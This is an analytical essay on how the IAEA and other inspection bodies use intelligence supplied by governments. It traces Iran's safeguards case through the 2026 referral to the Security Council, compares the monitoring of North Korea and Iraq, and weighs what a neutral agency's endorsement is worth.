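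In 2004 Albright's institute published satellite pictures showing that Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of the weapons effort, had been razed. The agency used the pictures to ask for access and got it that June. By then there was nothing left to sample, and Iran would not let inspectors examine the rubble it had carted away. Iran said that the city had taken the land for an expressway and that the agency had closed the matter in 2004. The agency later had questions about a uranium metal disc at the site. In May 2022 it said it had no more questions about the disc, but assessed that Iran should have declared the work.

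The claim that processed uranium was present at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan is not laundered, whoever supplied the leads, because it passed a test that it could have failed. But a swab cannot distinguish a weapons programme from other undeclared work, and it cannot date an explosion.

### The report of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Director General Rafael Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. In this report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency wrote that it had evaluated "all safeguards-relevant information" available to it. That phrase covers both the inspectors' own samples and a rival state's files.

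Its main conclusion was that three locations, and possibly others, had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s, as quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. Accounts differ on which three locations were meant. UN News (2025) reports that Grossi was referring to Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, where inspectors had found particles. Albright and colleagues list Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, and describe Turquzabad as the place where Iran stored the programme's remnants from 2009 onward. Their list makes more sense, because a yard first used in 2009 could hardly have been part of a programme that ended years earlier.

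The agency also stated that it had no credible indications of such a programme at present. In *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the Arms Control Association therefore read the report as clear evidence of past violations but no evidence of a current illicit programme. Iran quoted the agency's statement in its defence. But Grossi told the Board that the agency could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful unless Iran helped resolve the open questions.

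Much of the new detail went well beyond anything a swab could reveal. According to Albright and colleagues, who wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, the agency assessed that:

- at Lavisan-Shian in 2003, people had at least twice drilled and processed natural uranium to make neutron initiators, some of which were then tested with explosives;
- at Marivan in the same year, four explosive tests had used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, and Iran had planned a "cold test", which is a trial of a complete device with ordinary uranium in place of weapons-grade uranium;
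- at Varamin, staff had sorted the equipment by contamination before shipping it out, and Iran considered five of the 13 containers "essential".

The agency had no information on whether the cold test took place. It did not publish where each detail came from, but a list of containers marked "essential" reads like part of an Iranian inventory, and the archive is the most likely source.

The claim about initiators is the most awkward of these. The agency drew no separate conclusion about initiators in 2015, but ten years later it stated that Iran had made them. It had no sample from Lavisan-Shian, so it tried to check the claim against Iran's uranium accounts.

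Iran admitted that it had misstated the quantities at its uranium conversion plant and filed a new declaration. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024), the correction exposed another gap, at JHL, that measurement errors could not explain. The IAEA now assessed that conversion experiments at JHL had produced about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal, and that the metal for the initiators came from that material. In 2015 it had attributed an earlier shortfall at the same laboratory to normal measurement uncertainty.

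If Iran's corrected figures had balanced, they would have undermined the accusation, because there would have been no missing uranium metal to drill. The gap shows only that the accusation is possible. The agency could not tell whether the metal had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden, so the claim that it was made into finished initiators still depended on other information. Of everything in the 2025 report, this claim comes closest to laundering, although the agency did more to test it than it had done to test the computer modelling ten years earlier.

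Iran complained, fairly, that the agency had first raised the initiators, the metal, the uranium hexafluoride cylinders at Varamin and the "structured" programme in the report, without discussing them with Iran beforehand. Iran could no longer rely on the Additional Protocol's right to clarify inconsistencies, because it had stopped applying the protocol in 2021, but the agency could still have asked first. The agency had waited more than 20 years to describe this work and could probably have waited a few more weeks, although the Board had set a deadline of spring 2025.

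### From the finding to the referral

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations" since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Most were failures to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at the locations. As with North Korea in 1993, the Board could reach that finding without endorsing every claim in the intelligence. The UK government argued in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) that Grossi's report "speaks for itself".

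Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency asked to see it immediately and Iran agreed, but inspectors never went because Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next morning. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

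Inspectors returned to Iran in late August and visited the Bushehr power plant. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections after the attacks. Iran was to report on the bombed sites and the material in them "at the earliest possible time", and inspections elsewhere would take place with the usual advance notice. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) of 12 November records that inspectors had visited Bushehr several times, as well as four undamaged facilities in Tehran, including JHL. Iran counted 11 inspections since the end of August. None had taken place at a bombed facility, and Iran had not sent its report on the bombed sites.

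The Cairo arrangement ended on 20 November 2025, when the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran wrote to Grossi that the arrangement was over. This correspondence appears in the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which an Iranian news site published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (Tabnak, 2026). In January 2026 the agency warned that without information and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally unenforceable and practically impossible.

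The agency had meanwhile noticed regular vehicle traffic in satellite pictures of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to go in, and Iran refused. In a confidential report to members on 27 February, it urged Iran to allow inspections and drew attention to Isfahan. A Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail, *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026), said Washington could use the report to support its case while President Trump was massing forces in the region. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the agency again stopped its inspections.

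In June 2026 the Board repeated its finding and demanded a full account of Iran's uranium. A week later Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site, with the agency supervising, as part of a final agreement. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the Board needed a separate resolution because its June 2025 resolution had found non-compliance but had not reported it to the Council. Under the agency's Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, counts three meetings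 at which the Board had put off doing so.

By then the case against Iran had two parts. The older part concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites and had begun partly with intelligence from another state. The newer part did not depend on intelligence, because the agency was reporting that it could not verify Iran's enriched uranium. Before the June 2025 attacks, it had estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, and it had verified nearly all of that itself. Enriched further, this would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure. The agency aims to check such material every month, but when it reported on 13 November 2026, it had been unable to do so for 17 months.

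In that report the agency could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted it. Grossi proposed "technical and gradual measures" to get inspectors back, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran had already written on 3 November that inspections could not resume normally while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. The agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Grossi repeated his proposal to the Board on 18 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), which also described continuing clashes between American and Iranian forces in the Gulf. JNS reported that agency staff had visited Iran only once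 since the 2025 war, but the agency's account of that autumn lists many more inspections.

### Iran's charges of collusion

Iran's central charge is that the agency let Israel determine its conclusions. In its June 2025 note, Iran said the main assessments derived "entirely" from Israeli documents and claims. It pointed out that Israel, which has never joined the NPT, attacks Iranian facilities and assassinates Iranian nuclear scientists. A state that hostile to Iran might well forge evidence, so the agency had reason to treat Israeli material more carefully than most.

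"Entirely" goes too far, however, because Israel did not run the laboratory that found the particles, and the discrepancy in the uranium accounts emerged partly from Iran's own corrected declaration. Iran had a stronger case about Marivan, where it objected to the use of photographs of uncertain authenticity, and about the containers' route from Varamin to Turquzabad, which it said the agency had traced using a single poor-quality satellite image.

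Iran also argued that the agency should use only "verified, credible, and non-controversial sources". The first two conditions are sensible, but the third would let any accused government exclude evidence by disputing it.

Iranian officials and media have gone further and accused the agency of passing secrets to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists. In its June 2025 note, Iran mentioned the assassinations but did not make this accusation. To prove the accusation, Iran would have to show that particular information went from the agency to Israel and could not have got there another way. A list of names would not be enough, because Israel could have learned many names from the archive it seized or from its own spies.

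The 2025 report does describe a breach of the agency's secrecy, but the breach benefited Iran. Albright and colleagues say the agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. They do not explain how Iran got them. If Iran could obtain such papers, Israel's intelligence services might be able to as well, without help from anyone in the agency. So even if Iran is wrong about collusion, it could still have good reason to worry about what inspectors write down.

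Iran also argued that the Board had closed all these matters in 2015. Grossi replied in a letter of 13 October 2026 that the recent resolutions dealt with possible undeclared material that the agency had identified since 2020 and Iran had not explained, not with the issues in the 2015 report. That is a good answer for the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, but it is less convincing for the initiators, which the agency had examined in 2015 and took up again in the 2025 report.

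*Iran Response to IAEA Board Report*, a post on the blog Soldier of the Pen by a long-standing member of the safeguards staff, called Iran's accusations of political bias unjustified but found some of Iran's points credible. Grossi had often publicly voiced serious concern about Iran's highly enriched uranium, which Iran was allowed to make under safeguards. The blogger thought Iran might be right that these statements went beyond the agency's job of verifying agreements. Grossi's remarks make it easier for Iran to present him as a party to the dispute, though they are not evidence of collusion.

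### Why the inspectors lost access

The dates poorly support the conclusion these complaints might suggest, that the agency lost its access because it had used Israeli intelligence. Iran's own figures, taken from an agency report, show 493 inspections in the country in 2024, at least five years after the agency began asking about the undeclared locations. Iran resented the investigation throughout that time but still admitted inspectors to its declared facilities more than once a day on average.

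Iran had also reduced inspectors' access in ways that cannot be blamed on the bombing of 2025. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule requiring early notice of new plants. It blamed the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and Europe's failure to make up for it. In June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. As a result, the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production and does not expect to be able to restore that knowledge (IAEA, 2025).

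Iran also barred several experienced inspectors, saying it was responding to the "political action" of three European states on the Board. Intelligence probably did play an indirect part here. Foreign documents had helped to raise questions about the undeclared locations, the Board passed resolutions when Iran did not answer them, and Iran retaliated against the inspectors. It is hard to say how much of Iran's anger was about the source of the questions rather than the questions themselves.

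Inspections collapsed in June 2025 simply because Iran was being bombed. Inspectors stopped work, and the agency took them out of the country. The agency lost access to the new Isfahan plant for the same reason, calling off a visit that Iran had agreed to.

From July 2025 onwards the two causes are hard to separate. Iran justified its suspension law by citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and had recalled resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of the UN Charter. But he called on "all parties" to show restraint, and Iran wanted him to condemn Israel and the United States. Iran's distrust of the agency on this point arose from what the agency had said about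 the bombing, and would not have existed without the bombing.

The inspections of autumn 2025 are the most useful evidence of Iran's motives, and they suggest that it was rationing access, perhaps to bargain with it. Iran let inspectors into JHL, the laboratory whose missing uranium was part of the case against it, which would have been odd if it had simply regarded the agency as an arm of Israeli intelligence. It opened some of its 13 undamaged facilities but refused access to others, so safety at damaged buildings was not the only obstacle. It also made further cooperation depend on its Supreme National Security Council.

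By the summer of 2026 Iran had reduced access again, refusing inspections at JHL and the Tehran research reactor that it had allowed the previous autumn. The February war is one likely reason, but the Board's resolution of November 2025 had already ended the Cairo arrangement, so comparing the two periods cannot separate their effects. The memorandum of June 2026 is some evidence that distrust was not the main obstacle, since Iran was willing to let the agency supervise the dilution of its uranium in return for a wider settlement.

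Iran could have at least three motives for refusing to open the bombed sites. It may fear that an inspection report on which halls survived would help someone plan another attack, even if the agency did not intend to share it with them. It may be hiding uranium, or it may be keeping the uranium's location uncertain so that it has something to bargain with. Its spokesmen talk almost entirely about attacks and threats, but they would do so whatever the motive, because that explanation blames someone else.

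No one can know what Iran would have done after the resolution of 12 June 2025 if Israel had not attacked. Before the vote, an Iranian official quoted by Iran International warned that the agency "shouldn't expect continued constructive cooperation". Yet Iran agreed to the Isfahan visit after the vote, and it had only a day to carry out any threat before Israel attacked.

The strikes and the intelligence are also hard to treat as separate causes, because Agency reports that had drawn partly on Israeli information may have helped Israel and the United States to justify their attacks. If so, the use of that information contributed to the loss of access even where the bombing was the immediate reason. The timing suggests a link, since attacks came one day after the resolution of June 2025 and one day after the report of February 2026. But such campaigns take more than a day to prepare, so neither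 document can have prompted the planning. Israeli and American government records would be needed to establish whether either affected the final decision.

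## What an agency's endorsement is worth and what lending it costs

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* called the move largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. The same step had mattered much more in 2006. After that referral, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions when Iran refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A referral could add less pressure in 2026 because Russia and China, which had voted with the Board's majority in 2006, now voted against it, and the old sanctions had already returned the year before.

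### Whom a neutral body persuades

Powerful states often take a coercive policy to an international organisation even when they could act alone. Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* explains this by drawing on research into committees in the US Congress. Legislators cannot study every bill, so they rely on committees. If a committee's members all want the same thing, its approval of a bill means little to other legislators, because it would probably have approved the bill anyway. Approval is more informative if the members disagree with one another and their middle opinion is close to that of the whole chamber.

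Thompson argues that a coalition of like-minded governments adds little credibility to the claims of the government that assembled it, but that Security Council approval carries more weight with outsiders because the Council's 15 members have different interests and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a listener initially thinks a charge has a 20% chance of being true.

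| Who judges the charge | Approves if true | Approves if false | Chance after approval | Chance after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accuser's allies | 90% | 70% | 24% | 8% |
| A mixed body | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| The accused state's allies | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |

The accuser's allies approve so many false charges that their approval barely changes the listener's mind. Approval from friends of the accused is the most convincing, but an accuser can rarely get it. The mixed body is the most useful of the three because it approves most true charges and few false ones.

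Thompson distinguishes two audiences, foreign leaders and foreign publics. He assumes the leaders already understand the policy but do not know how far the accuser means to go. A government that accepts an organisation's conditions, delays and scrutiny signals that its aims are limited, because it gives up some freedom that a more aggressive government would want to keep. Foreign publics know much less, so they look for a shortcut, such as whether a neutral body agrees. His main case is the Gulf War of 1990–91. The United States obtained 12 Security Council resolutions on Iraq before it used force, and almost 40 countries contributed personnel.

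Thompson's argument needs some changes to fit secret intelligence. It treats leaders as well informed, but the leaders of a country without spy satellites may know no more about a hidden enrichment plant than their citizens do, so they need a shortcut too. The signal of restraint is also weaker, because a government usually hands over its documents in private, where few others can see it accept scrutiny.

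The IAEA also endorses a charge in two stages. The Secretariat's judgement carries weight because its experts can test the evidence, and the Board's does for the reason Thompson gives, that its members want different things. An accuser may win one endorsement without the other, or win both and still fail to persuade the governments that matter most.

### Polls and experiments

Thompson reports that in a poll released in January 2003, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over President Bush's administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. The UN was therefore more credible than the American government even in an allied country. But the poll measured what people expected to believe, and it asked about a disagreement, whereas a government that passes intelligence through an agency hopes the agency will agree with it.

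In an experiment described in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi, Reifler and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about a hypothetical military mission and varied only which institutions supported it. Endorsement by international organisations raised support, chiefly among people who valued those organisations and had little confidence in the president. People who already trusted the president presumably had less need of a second opinion.

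*The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter, 2004) examines real uses of force by the United States. It estimates that the usual rise in a president's approval rating was as much as nine percentage points larger when the Security Council supported him. But a president with a good case may win over both the Council and the public, so the Council's support may not have caused the whole difference.

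Both studies are about Americans supporting a war by their own government, and neither asked people to judge whether a foreign state was hiding a laboratory. A closer test would give everyone the same accusation and vary its source: a government, inspectors who had tested the claim, or inspectors who were repeating what a government had told them. If people found the last two equally convincing, that would be good evidence that laundering intelligence through an agency works.

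### How the Board voted on Iran

The Board votes in closed session, and the counts usually reach the public through diplomats. The table lists its main resolutions on Iran since the 2011 annex. Some rows add up to fewer than 35 because not every member voted.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2011 | Alleged weapons work | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| 13 September 2012 | Lack of answers about that work | 31 | 1 | 3 |
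| 15 December 2015 | Closing the investigation | No vote taken | – | – |
| 19 June 2020 | Access to undeclared sites | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 June 2022 | Unexplained uranium at the sites | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 17 November 2022 | The same | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 June 2024 | The same, and barred inspectors | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 21 November 2024 | Request for a comprehensive report | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
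| 20 November 2025 | Enriched uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | The same | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Support fell while the physical evidence improved. In 2011 the case depended heavily on documents from one state, and 32 members voted for the resolution. By June 2025 inspectors had found processed uranium at three undeclared sites, but only 19 members voted for the finding of non-compliance. This suggests that governments weighed more than the evidence when they voted.

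More likely, other factors affected the votes as well. Most members hold their seats for two years, so the 19 and the 32 were largely different countries. Relations between Russia and the West had also collapsed, although 30 members still voted for the resolution of June 2022, less than four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Some governments may have feared giving Israel or the United States a justification for an attack, and could have abstained for that reason even if they accepted everything in the laboratory reports.

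A vote in favour can be equally misleading. Russia "cried foul", as Hibbs puts it, when the annex appeared in November 2011, yet it voted for the resolution ten days later. The resolution called for dialogue and imposed no penalties, so Russia could support it without accepting the annex.

Alliances also affect votes. Russia and China have voted against every contested resolution on Iran since 2020. Burkina Faso joined them in November 2024 and June 2025, and Niger has done so since November 2025. Burkina Faso and Niger both have military governments that have moved closer to Russia.

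The two votes of 2026 are easier to compare because the same governments sat on the Board. The June text left out a referral to the Security Council, although Western officials had discussed one, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. The September text included the referral and won two more votes. Between the votes, the agency reported no new evidence of weapons work, but its 1 September report described a "continued refusal to engage". The governments that changed their votes may have lost patience with Iran, or Western diplomats may have persuaded them.

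Even governments that reject the agency's conclusions use its facts. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the Board's November 2026 meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They pointed out that inspectors had worked only at the Bushehr power plant since February, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* describes a statement in which the three countries cited the Director General's report and used the same inspections as evidence of Iran's good faith. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the agency's record but did not dispute it. An agency can therefore be useful as a source of agreed facts even when it no longer changes anyone's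 vote.

### Two monitors of North Korea

The UN tried something closer to Thompson's mixed body with a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which no longer exists. The Security Council set it up in 2009 with up to seven members and raised the limit to eight in 2013. They included experts from Russia and China as well as the United States, Japan and South Korea. The panel had no spies or satellites and relied heavily on what governments told it. It wrote to the states and companies it suspected and often published their replies.

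Because the panel's membership was mixed, Russian and Chinese experts could object to a passage and delay or weaken a report. But a finding that survived their objections was harder to dismiss as an American claim.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members of the Council voted to keep it and China abstained. Russia had wanted a time limit on the sanctions, but it also had a more immediate reason to end the panel, which was investigating reports that North Korea was sending it weapons. In one of the panel's last investigations, monitors travelled to Ukraine and examined the debris of a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January. They concluded that it was a North Korean Hwasong-11 series missile. Their inspection tested the accusers' claim, because the debris could have turned out to be from a different missile.

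That October, 11 governments announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European states. No member has a reason to protect North Korea or Russia, so the team can publish findings that the panel would have struggled to agree on. Its first report, in May 2025, was on military cooperation between the two countries and stated that North Korea had supplied Russia with as many as nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024.

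The replacement is also less vulnerable to a veto, but, as Thompson's argument predicts, it is weaker because the governments that make the accusation also judge it. A sceptical listener in Brazil or Indonesia has little more reason to believe the team than to believe Washington and Seoul. By the working test, the team does not launder its members' claims, since everyone knows whose claims they are, but for the same reason it can't add much authority to them.

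The comparison also shows that a mixed body is most at risk when its findings are most useful. Russia tolerated the panel for about 15 years, then ended it when the evidence began to concern Russia. The IAEA is better protected because its Secretariat does not need Security Council votes to continue, but the agency still needs money and votes from its members, including those it may one day have to accuse.

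### Suppliers choose the cases

An agency that relies on governments for leads sees only what they choose to share. Carnegie and Carson point out that outsiders may learn that France gave a tribunal evidence against one Serbian leader but cannot tell whether France withheld evidence about others. The agency cannot correct for such omissions because it does not know what was left out.

The most obvious bias is towards exposing rivals and protecting friends. A second bias comes from what the supplier thinks publicity will achieve. In a 2018 article, Carnegie and Carson examined 13 secret nuclear programmes that the United States knew about, using declassified American records where they could. In five cases (Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and Iraq before 1990), American officials thought the violator was unlikely to back down and other states were likely to follow. Carnegie and Carson's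 model predicts silence under those conditions, and they concluded that the United States had concealed all five programmes. It shared what it knew about the other eight, including those of South Korea and Taiwan, so friendship alone did not determine whether it shared intelligence.

Israel is their clearest example. By 1969 American officials believed that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or weapons of their own, and that countries further away would lose interest in the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding to keep the matter quiet.

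The records are good evidence of how officials reasoned about Israel, but weaker evidence for the overall pattern. There are only 13 cases, and Carnegie and Carson had to judge from official papers whether each violator seemed likely to back down. Officials who wanted to protect a useful partner also had a reason to write that pressure would be futile. "Publicity" in this study includes private warnings to other governments, so not all eight disclosed cases reached the IAEA.

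If the pattern holds, an agency will hear least about the programmes that governments consider irreversible. A state with no reported violations may have complied, or its patrons and enemies may both have decided to say nothing. Carnegie and Carson's model also implies that governments who know about this practice will trust the rules less, because they will suspect unreported violations. They suggest that an organisation with less freedom to conceal might sometimes help.

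The usual remedy is for the agency to collect more information itself, mainly by buying satellite pictures and searching trade and scientific records. This works well for checking a lead, as the radar image of Dair Alzour showed, but there is less evidence that it finds hidden sites. The agency's own samples raised the first doubts about North Korea's plutonium, but outside information pointed to the suspected waste stores. Private researchers can fill some of the gap. Albright's institute found the demolition of Lavisan-Shian in satellite pictures and published the finding, so at least one important lead on Iran did not depend on a government's permission.

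An easier remedy would be for an agency to publish each year how many governments had given it leads, how many leads it had followed and how many it had rejected. It could do this without naming any supplier or suspect. This would not remove the bias, but members could see whether a few governments or many were choosing the agency's cases.

### Depending on the supplier

An agency may also hesitate to offend a government whose information it expects to need later. The government does not have to threaten anything, because staff know that it can stop sending material, refuse to answer questions about old material, or use originator control to keep a document out of a report. Hibbs notes that member states have been unwilling to increase the IAEA's budget even as nuclear activity has grown, which makes free intelligence harder to refuse.

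Mohamed ElBaradei's record suggests that an agency can reject a powerful supplier's evidence and still receive more. He exposed the Niger papers as forgeries in March 2003, embarrassing the United States just before it invaded Iraq. American officials still briefed his staff on the Iranian documents in July 2005 because they needed the agency's endorsement, so each side depended on the other.

ElBaradei faced personal consequences, though. The Bush administration opposed his reappointment, and in December 2004 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence was listening to his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats in search of grounds to remove him. The administration gave way only in June 2005, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with his agency that year. A director with less support from other members might have lost the job, and later directors would have noticed.

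Laboratory analysis is the best protection against this kind of dependence. The IAEA analyses samples at its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and at approved laboratories in member states. It labels the samples with code numbers and does not tell the analysts which country they came from. A government that wanted to influence the result would have to corrupt several laboratories without knowing which sample mattered. This is partly why the uranium found at Turquzabad was persuasive. But laboratories can test only what inspectors bring them, and much of the disputed evidence on Iran consisted of documents.

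### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

The most serious harm occurs when information also flows from inspectors to the intelligence services that help them. This happened to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in April 1991 to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work.

UNSCOM had no intelligence service and very few permanent staff. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, which flew over Iraq in the UN's name with an American pilot. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, had little choice but to accept such help, because Iraq was lying about its weapons and moving documents and equipment before inspections.

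UNSCOM's distrust of Iraq proved justified in 1995, when Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected that August, Iraq also handed over a large store of papers it had hidden. Inspectors now wanted to find out who was hiding evidence. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who led this work, took U-2 photographs to Israel, where intelligence officers helped interpret them. From 1996 inspectors also carried radio scanners into Iraq to hear whether guards were emptying a site as a team approached.

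The security services that UNSCOM inspectors suspected of hiding weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the inspectors had a legitimate reason to gather information that was also valuable for other purposes. A recording of guards moving missile parts might also reveal where Saddam slept or how his bodyguards communicated. UNSCOM had to send the recordings to friendly governments because it could not decode them alone, and it could not control what those governments did with them. By Ritter's account, the United States took over the eavesdropping in 1998 and shared little of the resulting intelligence with UNSCOM.

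American intelligence also used UNSCOM without its knowledge, as Barton Gellman reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraqi Military Via U.N.*, published in *The Washington Post* in March 1999. Inspectors had installed cameras at Iraqi factories and a chain of radio relays to carry the pictures to Baghdad. American technicians who built and maintained the relays hid equipment in them that intercepted Iraqi military communications. Even strict control over its own files would therefore not have kept UNSCOM from hosting an espionage operation.

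In December 1998 UNSCOM's second chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Many of the targets belonged to the security services and the Republican Guard. Some analysts concluded that the two countries had chosen these targets partly with information from inspectors, although they also had their own intelligence sources. American officials admitted that the United States had helped UNSCOM to eavesdrop but said the purpose was to find weapons. Ekéus told Swedish radio in 2002 that governments, especially the American one, had tried to use inspections for other purposes, including locating Saddam Hussein.

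UNSCOM's inspectors never returned to Iraq. The spying was only part of the reason, since Iraq had obstructed them from the beginning and had ended most cooperation months before the main newspaper reports. But the reports confirmed Iraq's long-standing accusation and made UNSCOM very hard for Russia, China and France to defend. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and Iraq had no UN weapons inspections from the end of 1998 until November 2002.

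The new body, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as UN staff and paid them from UN funds. Hans Blix, who led it, insisted that governments should supply intelligence and get nothing in exchange, though the risk was that they would then supply less. UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite pictures.

UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for less than four months, so it was only a brief test of the remedy. No comparable spying scandal emerged, and governments did supply leads, but the leads were poor. Blix told the BBC in June 2003 that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence had pointed to, and nothing connected with weapons of mass destruction. The one-way rule was probably not to blame, because Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles that better leads could have revealed.

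A one-way rule stops official exchanges, but it doesn't stop an inspector from reporting privately to his own government or a supplier from hiding a microphone in a camera. To guard against hidden devices, an agency needs engineers who can open and check whatever it is given, and preferably equipment it has bought itself. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* repeats Iran's claim that the United States sees inspectors' information and could use it to choose targets. The claim is unproven, but after UNSCOM the agency cannot answer it simply by saying that such things do not happen.

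### Members contest the practice

Governments that distrust the intelligence may also challenge the agency's right to use it. In 2012 the dispute was about state-level safeguards. The IAEA had mostly planned inspections by type of facility, so it treated similar plants in different countries similarly. It now wanted to plan for each country as a whole, using everything it knew about that country. According to Hibbs, the agency told members that each state would have its own regime and could not negotiate it.

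This made a false tip more dangerous. Under the older approach, inspectors could ignore a tip they could not confirm. If tips also influenced how often inspectors came and what they looked for, a rival could burden a country with extra inspections without proving an accusation. The country might not know why inspectors were paying it more attention.

Russia had its own grievances too. Hibbs writes that it disliked how the agency had handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. Russia was also surprised in 2009, when American intelligence revealed a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow. Amano acknowledged in December 2012 that members were asking "how far we should go". Hibbs warned that a coalition of unwilling states could set back the whole reform.

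Amano gave the Board a written explanation in August 2013, but the critics wanted more. A much longer paper followed in August 2014, assuring members that the state-level approach gave inspectors no new rights and states no new obligations, and describing how staff assessed outside information. Member states welcomed the clarifications at the agency's annual General Conference the following month. The agency kept its reform and its freedom to use intelligence, but it went through two years of argument and had to give written assurances that members can now hold it to.

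The assurances helped to end that dispute, but Russia has kept objecting. In September 2026 it joined China and Iran in a statement that the referral of Iran "lacks a legal basis", the Arms Control Association reports. The three had already called recent reports by the Director General political, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. Written procedures are more likely to reassure undecided governments than those with an ally to protect.

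Stating where each claim comes from should also reassure the undecided, and the 2011 annex offers some evidence that it works. The agency attributed the later allegations to "a Member State" or "two Member States", so a reporter could point out on the day of publication how thin the sourcing was. This probably weakened those allegations, but it also let readers give more credit to the claims the agency had checked.

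A right of reply has changed results too. Syria's explanation of the particles at its research reactor prompted sampling, and the results supported the explanation. The agency also accepted Iran's account of the uranium at Marivan as possible. In both cases the accused could answer without seeing a secret document. Replies to documents have no similar record, because the states that supply them have rarely let the accused keep a copy.

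### When officials look partial

An agency's endorsement also loses value if people think its leader would have given it anyway. In October 2009, the American mission in Vienna sent Washington a cable about its meetings with Yukiya Amano, the incoming Director General. WikiLeaks obtained the cable, and newspapers published it in late 2010. It described Amano as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme.

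The cable is a diplomat's summary, not a transcript. The mission had a reason to present Amano as a success because it had supported his candidacy. Amano had just won a close election with American help, which gave him a reason to be agreeable. But Iran and other critics could now quote the American government to support their complaint.

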